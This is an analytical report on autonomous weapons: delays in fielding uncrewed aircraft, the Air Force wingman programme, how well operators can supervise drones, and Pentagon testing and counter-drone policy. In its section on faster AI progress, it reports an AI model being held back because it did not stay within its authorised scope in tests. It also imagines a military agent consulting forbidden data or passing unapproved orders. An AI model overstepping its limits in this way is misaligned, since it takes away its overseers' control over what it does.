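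Ukraine may already have the material for a much better measurement. Its units submit videos of their strikes to earn points, which they exchange for equipment. If independent reviewers examined a random sample of 300 strikes by guided drones and found no wrong targets, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such strikes were wrong, counting only mistakes that a video can reveal. They would miss civilians hidden in the back of a truck, for example. To tell whether careful pilots or accurate software prevented mistakes, they would also need recordings of the targets that the software proposed and the pilots rejected.

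## How schedules for autonomous weapons have held

The United States has usually fielded large autonomous weapons years later than planned, and some that Congress wanted by 2010 have still not arrived. Small drones in Ukraine have reached combat much faster. The published schedules cover aircraft, software and headquarters, but none of the main ones sets a date for showing that operators catch wrong attacks, so a weapon can arrive on time without that evidence.

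### Forecasts since the 1990s

In the late 1990s DARPA thought uncrewed aircraft could be attacking air defences and distant targets by about 2009 or 2010, FlightGlobal reported. The agency planned to demonstrate one in 2001 or 2002, and the demonstration came almost on time. Boeing's experimental X-45A first flew in May 2002 and dropped an unarmed bomb in 2004. But the Pentagon cancelled the follow-on programme in 2006, and the effort produced no operational aircraft.

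Congress set more ambitious goals in a defence act passed in 2000. According to *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), a third of the aircraft used for deep strikes (attacks far behind the front) were to be uncrewed by 2010. A third of ground combat vehicles were to be uncrewed by 2015. The committee behind the goals added $246.3 million to speed up the technology. The act called only for remotely controlled vehicles, so the services could have met both goals without any autonomy.

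By 2010 the Air Force was flying armed Predator and Reaper drones by remote control, but they were too slow and vulnerable for deep strikes against a well-defended country. In 2009 the Pentagon had cancelled Future Combat Systems, a programme that was to include armed ground robots. The Army is still working on such robots, and a spending plan described by Defense One (2026) gives it $74 million for an Autonomous Ground Fighting Vehicle.

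Later forecasts came closer. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?*, a 2005 Pentagon roadmap suggested that drones might fly missions against enemy aircraft as early as 2020 and showed them starting to do the work of older fighters between 2020 and 2025.

In 2015 Mica Endsley, the Air Force's outgoing chief scientist, told reporters that uncrewed escorts for crewed fighters were five to ten years away, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Endsley, a human-factors engineer who had studied how people lose track of automated systems, said the flight leader would use his own jet's sensors to aim the escorts' weapons. A drone flew with F-35 fighters in a 2024 test, so her estimate was about right for a first demonstration but too early for fielding.

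| Forecast | What was promised | What had arrived by then | Delay as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, late 1990s | Uncrewed strike aircraft in service by about 2009–10 | Experimental aircraft only | About 16 years so far |
| Congress, 2000 | A third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 | None publicly known | 16 years so far |
| Congress, 2000 | A third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015 | Nowhere near a third | 11 years so far |
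| Pentagon roadmap, 2005 | Uncrewed missions against aircraft from 2020 at the earliest | No such aircraft in service | 6 years so far from the earliest date |
| Endsley, 2015 | Uncrewed escorts by 2020–25 | Test flights with fighters, but none in service | About 1 year so far from the latest date |
| Replicator, 2023 | Thousands of drones by August 2025 | Hundreds | Unknown, because later totals are secret |
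| Air Force, February 2026 | Choice of wingman aircraft and mission software by the end of 2026 | Aircraft chosen in June, software still in competition | Aircraft early, software about 6 months late on current plans |

These forecasts are not a random sample, because people remember bold predictions that failed. Congress may also have set its goals more to push the services than to predict what they would do. We can't calculate an average delay in fielding because most of these delays haven't ended.

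The record suggests that the long delays come after a weapon has been demonstrated. Engineers demonstrated a strike drone and an escort roughly when they had expected to, but long delays followed when someone had to pay for the aircraft in quantity and fit them into an existing force. Someone who sees an impressive demonstration and expects the weapon in service two years later is probably expecting it too soon.

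### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in numbers. Current and former officials suggested that the Pentagon had delivered only hundreds by the deadline, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. The exact target is classified, and some executives at companies with contracts told The Washington Times (2025) that they didn't know it.

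In the month of the deadline, two former leaders of the programme defended it at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). T.S. Allen, who had directed the drone effort, said that thousands more drones were on contract and still being produced when he left, and called this "sort of mission accomplished". One Army brigade had owned no modern drones a year earlier, and its commander now counted them among his most lethal weapons in exercises.

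Aditi Kumar, former second-in-command of the Pentagon unit that ran Replicator, said the real aim was to change a slow buying culture. The programme deliberately backed some new companies that might not reach volume production in two years. It also spent heavily on software, because a commander can do little with thousands of drones without a good way to direct them. She regarded the accidents with drone boats as a normal part of testing.

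These gains are real, and a tight deadline probably produced more drones than a relaxed one would have. But Hicks promised a specific quantity by a specific date, and the programme fell far short even though some of its weapons, such as the Switchblade attack drone, were already in production. People involved told The Washington Times of causes including slow purchasing rules, suppliers that had only prototypes, wildfires in California, and a new administration that at first treated the programme as a low priority. Hardly any of these causes depended on how good the software was, so a forecast based on progress in AI would have missed most of them.

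The brigade's staff also spent about an hour giving Allen's office a list of things to fix. That is useful feedback, but neither the list nor a count of deliveries measures how well soldiers supervise the drones.

### The wingman programme

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is buying uncrewed wingmen, is the best evidence that the old pattern may be ending. General Atomics and Anduril won prototype contracts in April 2024 and flew their aircraft in August and October 2025, respectively. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called such a pace "almost unheard of in aircraft development", according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026).

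On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave both companies production contracts, four months ahead of schedule. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a goal of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade. The aircraft also appear to cost less than the programme's target, which was a third of the price of an F-35. Few American aircraft programmes are both early and cheap, so optimists have good reason to cite this one.

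#### The software competition

The Air Force buys the wingmen's mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft, and the software is less far along. As of February 2026, the Air Force planned to decide on both by the end of the year, according to FlightGlobal (2026). In June it decided only on the aircraft.

The US Air Force gave Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI six months to meet the criteria for initial operational capability "as best they can", in the words of Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). It will then narrow the field, pay for another six months of work and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The first cut could leave only one company, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. If it does, most of the apparent delay would disappear.

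The list of companies working on the software has kept changing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that there were five in July 2024 and that the Air Force confirmed two of them in February 2026. By June, the Air Force was paying three.

Buying the software separately lets the Air Force replace a disappointing program without replacing the aircraft. During tests in 2026, the companies handed control of an aircraft from one program to another in flight, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026). But switching programs makes supervision harder because each will make its own kinds of mistakes. A pilot who has learned when to distrust one would have to learn again with the next, and test results for the first pairing would not cover the second.

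#### The April crash

In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed at the company's airport in California. Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* attributes the crash to an autopilot program error. Flights resumed in May, roughly six weeks later, with corrected software. *The Loyal Wingman Arrives* (2026), a personal blog post, says the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The head of the programme, Timothy Helfrich, told reporters the crash played no role in the choice of supplier, according to Breaking Defense.

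The crash is weak evidence against the programme. Prototypes exist partly to reveal such errors, and six weeks is a short delay. But the error was in the software that keeps the aircraft flying, which engineers have decades of experience with, and not in the newer software that controls how it fights. Software also delayed the other prototype's first flight by months, because Anduril chose to fly it semi-autonomously from the start.

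A crash is also obvious. If mission software picked out the wrong aircraft in a simulated battle, the drone would keep flying normally, and testers would discover the error only by checking the software's choice against the correct one.

#### What the aircraft have shown

In February 2026 a General Atomics prototype flew with mission software for the first time, and a person on the ground sent it commands for more than four hours (Air Force Times, *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*, 2026). By mid-September an Anduril aircraft had fired an inert missile at a simulated target. *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* (UA.News) reports that the General Atomics and Anduril aircraft have both now launched missiles. In November several drone wingmen flew in formation under Shield AI's software and practised attacking aircraft beyond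 visual range (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026).

At the start of December four wingmen flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first exercise with a large force of crewed aircraft. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the wingmen for service. He said in September that the exercise would be their first live demonstration of a complete attack chain. He also wanted to learn basic things, such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" His question shows how early this work is and suggests that a pilot will select the targets, at least at first.

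An Air Force general has warned that pilots could be overwhelmed by data. In MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*, an official says that pilots the Air Force brought in to try the controls first wanted to see and direct everything the drone did, but asked to see less as they grew more comfortable. They may have learned which details matter, but they may also have become complacent, as volunteers did in laboratory studies of reliable automation. The Air Force could find out by planting errors and checking whether experienced pilots catch fewer of them than new pilots do.

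Helfrich expects the software to enter service as a "minimum viable product", a basic version that the Air Force will keep improving, according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*. The commander of the experimental unit would like to criticise the software after a flight and have a better version the next day. Daily updates would fix annoying faults quickly, but they would leave testers only one day of flying on each version, so the tests could show very little about rare errors.

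The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software satisfies its operators, which gives companies a strong reason to listen to pilots. But in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them relying too much on a machine. A company could therefore lose money by making pilots think before they accept a target, unless the Air Force also pays for a high catch rate.

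#### Which date the wingmen have reached

The wingmen have had their first demonstrations, including formation flight and missile launches. The Air Force has not yet fielded any, and expects to field the first towards the end of the decade.

Nobody has published evidence that pilots can dependably supervise the Air Force's planned drone wingmen. Such evidence could not yet exist for the finished system, because the Air Force has not chosen the mission software. A separate competition for command and control, which will probably shape the pilot's displays and controls, was also still open in June. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (January 2025) suggested that Congress ask whether the Air Force had planned adequately for testing large numbers of wingmen.

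### Current deadlines

The Pentagon has set several new dates in the past few months. In September Meink announced larger targets for wingmen and for Massed Modular Aircraft, a family of cheap drones meant to replace the Reaper. On 30 November the leaders of the project to create the Autonomous Warfare Command sent senior officials a one-page memo of deadlines, which Vincent obtained.

| Deadline | What is due |
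|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Guidance to the armed forces on setting up the new command, and instructions to the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress about the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nomination of the first permanent commander |
| Summer 2027 | Choice of the main supplier of wingman mission software |
| 1 October 2027 | Initial operational capability for the command |
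| 2029 | 100 Massed Modular Aircraft |
| End of the decade | More than 150 wingmen |
| 2032 | At least 500 wingmen and 500 Massed Modular Aircraft |

Creating the command requires legislation. If Congress does not pass it in time, the memo suggests that the defense secretary delegate powers he already has. The Pentagon could therefore meet the October 2027 date with a headquarters that has less authority than planned.

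The instructions on careers in robotics may matter most for supervision, because operators who stay in the job for years can practise recognising a machine's mistakes. Patriot crews had little chance to do this before 2003, and the services will probably repeat the Patriot's problems with many more weapons if they rotate people through the job after short courses.

The Massed Modular Aircraft has the least convincing schedule. In July the Air Force planned an initial capability of 20 aircraft in fiscal 2031, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*. Two months later Meink wanted 100 by 2029. The Air Force was still refining the programme's concept, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*, and Congress had yet to approve the money for the wingmen. The Air Force's chief of staff is more patient about the second batch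 of wingmen, and says the service should learn from the first before defining it.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Planners usually estimate how long a project will take by adding up the time for each step. The resulting dates tend to be optimistic because they leave out whatever the planners have not thought of, such as a change of government or a wildfire. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed starting instead from the outcomes of similar projects.

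In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, described the method in three steps. A forecaster picks a group of comparable past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project within that distribution. The forecaster should depart from the record only where there is good evidence that the new project differs.

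For the date of first fielding, the comparable cases are the six forecasts in the first table whose deadlines have passed. None delivered what it promised in time. A simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids treating success as impossible just because nobody has seen it yet:

chance that the next one succeeds = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past attempts + 2)

With no successes in six attempts, this gives a 1 in 8 chance of success. That starting estimate is probably too low, because famous failures are overrepresented in the sample and two of the six promises are almost the same.

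The wingman programme should have much better odds than 1 in 8, because its aircraft exist, two factories are building them, and its last big decision on the aircraft came early. These facts suggest that the Air Force will probably have some wingmen in an operational unit by about 2031, and that its chance of having more than 150 by the end of the decade is around even. Reaching 500 by 2032 looks less likely. If the Air Force had 150 at the end of 2030, it would need another 350 in two years. Anduril wants to build 150 a year, so the factories might be able to build that many, but Congress would have to pay for them and squadrons would have to absorb them.

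Ukrainian companies put terminal guidance for small drones into combat quickly because the modules were cheap, units could try them immediately and jamming made the need obvious. Russia's V2U drone also reached combat quickly. These cases are a better guide to when a new $100 module will reach the front than the history of American strike aircraft.

The choice of group hardly matters for dependable supervision, because neither has produced a public example of it. The Phalanx gun has been in service for more than 40 years, and 23 years have passed since the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but neither weapon appears to have a published catch rate. Navies and armies may have secret figures. Still, the record suggests that long service does not produce this evidence unless someone orders trials.

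### Whether faster AI will break the pattern

The strongest reason to doubt a forecast based on the past is that AI is now improving far faster than it was when Congress set its goals, and no earlier drone programme had help from anything that improved so quickly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, was at least 16 hours, which is about the most its current tasks can measure.

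But success half the time is a low standard for a weapon, and METR estimates that the tasks models can do 80% of the time are much shorter. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 59-minute tasks half the time, but only 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates in late 2025 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, nearly five times as long, and 27 minutes at 80%, less than twice as long.

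We can use the gap for a rough estimate of how long high reliability takes to follow occasional success. METR fits a curve in which each doubling of a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success on a given task by the same factor. At 50% success the odds are 1 to 1, at 80% they are 4 to 1, and at 99.9% they are 999 to 1. Going from 1 to 999 takes about five times as many doublings as going from 1 to 4, so:

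wait from 50% to 99.9% ≈ 5 × doubling time × log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

The logarithm is about 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's 80% horizon was doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a model would reach 99.9% reliability on a task about three years and four months after it first succeeded half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5's wider gap, it would take about five years and eight months.

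These figures are illustrative, since METR has not shown that its curve holds anywhere near 99.9%, and its tasks mostly involve software. Still, they suggest that reliability can take a long time to achieve even when progress is rapid. They also give optimists some support, because a wait of three to six years is much shorter than the delays to uncrewed strike aircraft.

Newer models are not always better at following limits. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Testing allowed OpenAI to find the problem before release, but a military agent with the same fault might consult forbidden data or pass orders to a system its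 commander had not approved.

#### What general models imply for weapons

General models can probably shorten the work on weapons software. They can write and check code, invent test scenarios and search flight recordings for odd behaviour. They can also help officers plan, as the software did in the Air Force's planning trials.

Using AI to write software faster shortens only part of the schedule. Suppose a programme takes ten years, four for writing software and six for flight tests, exercises, training and purchasing. If AI makes the writing five times as fast, the four years shrink to less than one, but the programme still takes almost seven. Simulation could shorten the testing too, though someone would still have to check the simulation against real flights.

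A general model's scores are a poor guide to how well a drone recognises targets. The drone's software has to run on a small computer, often without a radio link, and use whatever its camera can see through rain or smoke while an enemy tries to fool it. GPT-6.1 Astra's trouble staying within limits is also a poor guide to how a drone will behave, because a program that only tracks a chosen vehicle cannot start using a new tool. These results matter much more for AI agents in headquarters than for terminal guidance.

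The optimists' strongest argument is that machines could become so accurate that weak supervision hardly matters. If software proposed wrong attacks only 0.05% of the time, and the operator caught just 30% of them, the remaining error rate would be an excellent 0.035%. However, testers would need about 6,000 trials without an error to show that the machine was this accurate, and an enemy's new decoy could raise its error rate overnight. Faster AI progress could produce a very good weapon much sooner without speeding up the collection of this evidence as much.

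### When supervision could become dependable

The ranges below are inferences from the evidence on attention, testing, combat and schedules. No armed force appears to have published such dates. Each range starts from when ordinary operators could have a reasonably stable version of the weapon and adds a year or more for realistic trials with planted errors. The later end allows for delays, which are longer for weapons not yet in service. All the ranges assume that a force orders the trials in 2027 or as soon as the weapon is ready, and the dates will keep moving back if none does.

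| Weapon and use | When supervision could become dependable | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence guns in open water | 2028–2030 | The guns exist and their task is narrow, so trials are the main thing missing |
| Air defence in airspace shared with friendly aircraft | No date | Crews still misidentify aircraft, and no public measurement shows improvement |
| Drones with terminal guidance, against clearly military vehicles away from civilians | 2028–2032 | A pilot chooses each target, but frequent software updates weaken the evidence |
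| Wingmen, with a pilot selecting every target | 2031–2037 | The Air Force has not chosen the software, and fielding is due towards the end of the decade |
| Drones that search for tanks or warships away from civilians, then wait for approval | 2030–2036 | Waiting gives people time to look, but the radio link has to survive jamming |
| Swarms that attack one target a person has chosen | Not before 2031, with no upper limit | One careful check can cover many drones, but combat groups are still small |
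| Swarms whose drones each find their own targets | No date | Proposals can arrive faster than people can judge them |
| Drones that search for targets among civilians | No date | Neither software nor operators have shown that they can tell fighters from civilians reliably |
| Any weapon that chooses targets after losing its link | None possible | Nobody can stop a wrong attack |

The estimated range for wingman aircraft is 2031 to 2037. The earlier date assumes that the first aircraft enter service around 2030 and that trials with ordinary pilots take a year. The later date adds a five-year delay and a second year of trials. A wingman that a pilot clears to choose its own targets would need separate evidence, and there is no basis yet for estimating a date.

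No date for reliable human supervision can be estimated yet, because there is no series of measurements to extend, and 2030 and 2050 would both be guesses. Two or three published trials, run a few years apart under the same conditions, would be enough to start estimating one if they measured how often supervisors catch the weapon's errors. If a weapon has no communications link, however, better operators and better software cannot give a person the chance to intervene. Its users would have to rely on the machine's own error rate and on strict limits to where it may search.

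## The risks of planning on an early date and the risks of delay

Planners have to buy aircraft and train crews years before they know when supervision will be dependable. If they assume too early a date, units will have the weapons before operators can reliably catch the weapons' mistakes, but if they assume too late a date, soldiers will fight for years without equipment that might have saved them. The harm from too early a date usually comes from ordinary decisions about buying, staffing and testing, few of which look reckless at the time.

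### Aircraft bought before their software works

A force that orders aircraft and their software for the same year will probably get the aircraft first, because a factory can build airframes to a schedule but nobody can predict when the last serious software fault will be found. In July 2023, for example, the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35 fighters because the software for an upgrade was not ready. When it started accepting them again a year later, pilots could train in the new jets but not take them into combat.

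Uncrewed aircraft would be tempting to use early, because they can fly and shoot long before anyone knows how often their software picks the wrong target. The US Air Force ordered its first uncrewed wingmen about a year before it expects to choose the main supplier of their mission software. Suppose a crisis begins when 100 such aircraft are ready to fly but their software has passed only half its tests. The commander can send them or leave them on the ground. Many commanders would send them, and some would be right to. They would not face this choice if the air force had bought ten aircraft for trials and waited to order the rest.

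### Crews sized for a ratio nobody has shown

Suppose a force plans to fly 100 aircraft at once, with one operator for every five, so it needs 20 operators on duty. If trials later show that one person can properly supervise only two aircraft, it needs 50. Covering one post round the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so the force needs 250 trained operators instead of 100. A school that trains 50 a year would take three years to train the additional 150.

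In the meantime, the 20 operators on duty can either supervise 40 aircraft properly while the other 60 stay on the ground, or fly all 100 and watch five each, as planned. Flying all 100 takes no extra money or people, so a commander under pressure will probably do it.

The Air Force has faced a milder version of this problem. In 2015 it cut its daily combat patrols by Predator and Reaper drones from 65 to 60 because it could not keep enough crews. Each drone needed its own pilot, so the Air Force could not make up the shortage by giving each pilot more drones. With software that lets one person control five aircraft, a short-staffed force can assign more aircraft to each person, which is easier than cutting patrols but more dangerous.

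### A human check with no time in it

Orders can require an operator to approve every attack without leaving the operator any time to judge one. A simple load figure shows whether the time exists:

load = (aircraft × handling minutes each + proposed attacks × review minutes each) ÷ operator minutes available

Suppose that every hour each of the 100 aircraft needs six minutes of handling and proposes two attacks, and each proposal takes three minutes to review. Handling and reviewing then take 600 minutes each. Twenty operators have 1,200 minutes between them, so the load is exactly 1. The plan works only if nobody takes a break and no more than 20 aircraft need help at the same moment.

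If jamming doubles the handling time, handling alone takes all 1,200 minutes and leaves the operators no time for the 200 reviews. They can still press "approve" 200 times without reviewing anything. With 50 operators, the load under the same conditions would be 0.6.

Operators will probably neglect reviewing proposed attacks before they neglect flying the drones. A drone that drifts off course is easy to see, and someone will ask about it. A proposal that nobody read looks the same in the log as one that someone studied, unless the software records how long each review took. The force could then report truthfully that a person approved every attack, even if nobody had read some of the proposals. If it also recorded the operators' workload, commanders would know when to bring some aircraft home.

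### Tests cut to keep a date

When software arrives late and the fielding date does not move, testing time shrinks by the length of the delay. Suppose a programme allows 150 days for the 2,995 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the software arrives 100 days late, testers have time for only 1,000 trials. Even if none of those trials fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. A summary reporting only "no failures" would be true of both the full series and the short one.

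A weapon that really fails once in 500 attacks would pass the full series about one time in 400 and the short one about one time in seven.

Planning on an early date is likely to harm trials with ordinary crews most. These trials tend to come last because crews cannot practise properly until engineers have settled the displays and controls. A weapon can therefore arrive on time with decent evidence about the machine's performance but hardly any about its supervisor's. Since the cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office, fewer people have been in a position to object.

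### What auditors found in October 2026

Pentagon officials might still notice these problems and stop them. Part of that job belongs to the Responsible AI Division, a small group under the chief digital and AI officer. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, the congressional auditors, is a rare public account of how that work is going.

The auditors surveyed officials about ten AI projects, out of 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February. Some of the ten identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help people make decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets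 of responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once in use.

The three officials who did not know about monitoring matter more here than the six who reported risks, because a force that fields a weapon early and means to improve it in use depends on someone recording what goes wrong. Reporting risks is not necessarily a worrying sign, since a team has to look for risks to find them. Still, an official may be unaware of a monitoring plan that exists, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. A rate for all 378 projects also cannot be estimated from the ten selected.

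Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. A programme manager who is behind schedule can therefore put off applying them more easily than if they were binding.

The Pentagon authorised ten positions in 2023 for the office that promotes the tenets, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. A council where different parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

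The Pentagon agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. By 22 October it had done neither, and it did not answer NPR's question about when it would. Officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, so the agreement may have little effect for some time.

GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations, including one, still open, to decide who should identify its AI workforce and by when. GAO had noted in that earlier work that a national commission set 2025, which has now passed, as the target for the United States to be "AI-ready", and that the commission considered the Pentagon's shortage of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles.

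ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the auditors argued responsible practices let the department adopt AI faster. That seems right for a tool that soldiers would otherwise distrust and leave unused. The argument is less convincing for a weapon that soldiers already want and that needs only a signature, because another review would delay it. In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

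### What waiting costs

Delay can kill people. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 trucks built to deflect mine blasts. Roadside bombs killed more American troops there than anything else, but the Pentagon did not make such trucks its top purchasing priority until May 2007. The case is only a partial guide to autonomous weapons, which, unlike armoured trucks, can select the wrong target.

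Terminal guidance for drones is a closer example. If every launch exposes the crew to the same danger, the reported drop from eight or nine drones per target to one or two has cut the danger per target by at least three-quarters. Nobody has published a catch rate, so if Ukraine had waited for one, its pilots would still be taking those extra risks.

A rival's lead can also lead to deaths, but copying the rival's weapon is not always the remedy. Some versions of Russia's V2U attack drone have no operator link for Ukraine to jam. Ukraine can still use guns and interceptors against them, which are easier to supervise than a search drone of its own would be. The case for matching a rival is stronger when numbers decide the fight. If China could send 1,000 drones over the Taiwan Strait and the United States needed a pilot for each of its own drones, it might run out of pilots before it ran out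 of drones.

Nobody outside Russia and China knows how well their crews supervise near-autonomous weapons. A country that fields these weapons first may have gained an advantage, or it may have a large stock of weapons that hit the wrong targets.

Operators can learn some skills only through use, such as recognizing jamming on their own screens and knowing how their drones behave when the batteries are cold. A force that receives its first wingmen in 2035 will not start learning these skills until then. But a force keeps only the lessons it writes down. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, partly to see how prepared they were to share what they had learned. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon was among the agencies whose own policies hindered the collection of such lessons.

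Crews can build most of these skills in exercises rather than combat, and in an exercise someone can plant errors and count how many the crews catch. The need for practice is therefore a good reason to buy a few dozen aircraft early, but a much weaker reason to rush them into combat.

### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on equipment for stopping drones over American bases and other sites at home. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that it requires officials to treat slow approvals as operational risks. A spokesman for JIATF-401, the task force in charge, described the policy as "treating administrative delay as risk".

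The guidance puts most of the pressure on officials who reject requests. ExecutiveGov reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an official has not answered after 30 days, the person who made the request must notify Hegseth's office. Legal reviews of weapons should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. A corrected version of 5 November changed how offices send completed legal reviews to one another. It also instructs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

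The memorandum keeps a role for testing. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which carries the Pentagon's announcement, says that officials may give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk. The policy does not change the rules on operational use or authorise compromises to public safety. It counts a delivered system as a success only when trained people have permission to use it and can do so lawfully and safely. If the Air Force applied that standard to its wingmen, it could not count 150 aircraft as successes while it lacked the operators for them.

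Two of the provisions would work badly for software that learns from examples. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Engineers can usually tell what counts as a material change to a jammer, but they often cannot for a retrained targeting model, and a programme office might classify the retraining as a routine update. Officials must also use tests that other parts of the government have already run. This saves time when the conditions match, but a good result at a desert base is little evidence of how the system would perform at a base beside an airport.

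### When the same reasoning applies near civilians

Even defending a base can involve civilians. Guidance from January lets base commanders act beyond the fence line and judge a threat by the "totality of circumstances", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Task Force Issues New Counter-Drone Playbook*. Atlantic Council's *Don't wait for a disaster to develop strong US counter-drone capabilities* notes that many of the drones that alarmed people on the US East Coast in late 2024 belonged to hobbyists, but still argues against waiting. In November, federal agencies agreed to counter drones without compromising civilian safety, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*.

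The reasoning still suits this task fairly well. If the defenders are right that their target is a small drone, they destroy a machine with nobody in it. A mistake will often cost a hobbyist some money, though the harm could be far worse if debris falls or the defenders mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. People would also hear about most mistakes, because they would happen in the defenders' own country and the owners would complain.

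The balance changes when the target may contain people. Suppose a new attack drone would save two soldiers' lives a month, and proper trials with its crews would take six months. Waiting would lead to 12 more soldiers' deaths. Suppose also that units make 100 attacks a month, and that 3% of attacks with the untested drone are wrong, compared with 1% for the weapon it replaces. Over six months, the new drone would cause 12 additional wrong attacks.

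In open desert, the average wrong attack might kill 0.1 people, because most of the mistakes hit wrecks and empty vehicles. Fielding the drone at once would then kill about one person and save 12. Near a town, the average wrong attack might kill three people, so fielding it at once would kill 36 and still save 12. If the average wrong attack kills one person, fielding the drone at once kills as many people as it saves.

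This calculation is too simple to settle a real decision. The law of war does not let a commander trade civilian lives for soldiers' lives one for one, and the trials might reveal nothing that anyone can fix. Nobody knows the 3% figure before the trials, either. An official who has a good estimate of the losses from waiting, but none of wrong attacks, will tend to act on the estimate available. If officials have to record only the risk of inaction, they could go indefinitely without estimating wrong attacks.

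A fairer rule for weapons near civilians would make officials sign for approvals as well as refusals. In each approval, they would state the highest rate of wrong attacks consistent with the test results and name the person who will investigate strikes. The memorandum's logic would then apply well to guns that shoot down rockets over a town, where waiting is dangerous and the targets are not people. It would apply to guided drones only where pilots can clearly see what they are choosing to attack. It would not apply to drones that search for vehicles among civilians, because officials could not defend any rate of wrong attacks they signed for.

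### Ways to plan without knowing the date

Approving a weapon only for a narrow set of conditions lets a force use it early where the evidence is good. California took this approach with driverless taxis in 2022, when it allowed the company Cruise to charge for rides in part of San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph, and not in heavy rain or fog. Regulators extended the permission in August 2023, then suspended it that October after a car dragged a pedestrian. They could act within weeks because the accident happened on a city street. An army would need its own investigators to learn of a similar mistake behind enemy lines. It would also have to pay for separate trials in each new kind of terrain, and commanders would have to do without the weapon wherever it had not been approved.

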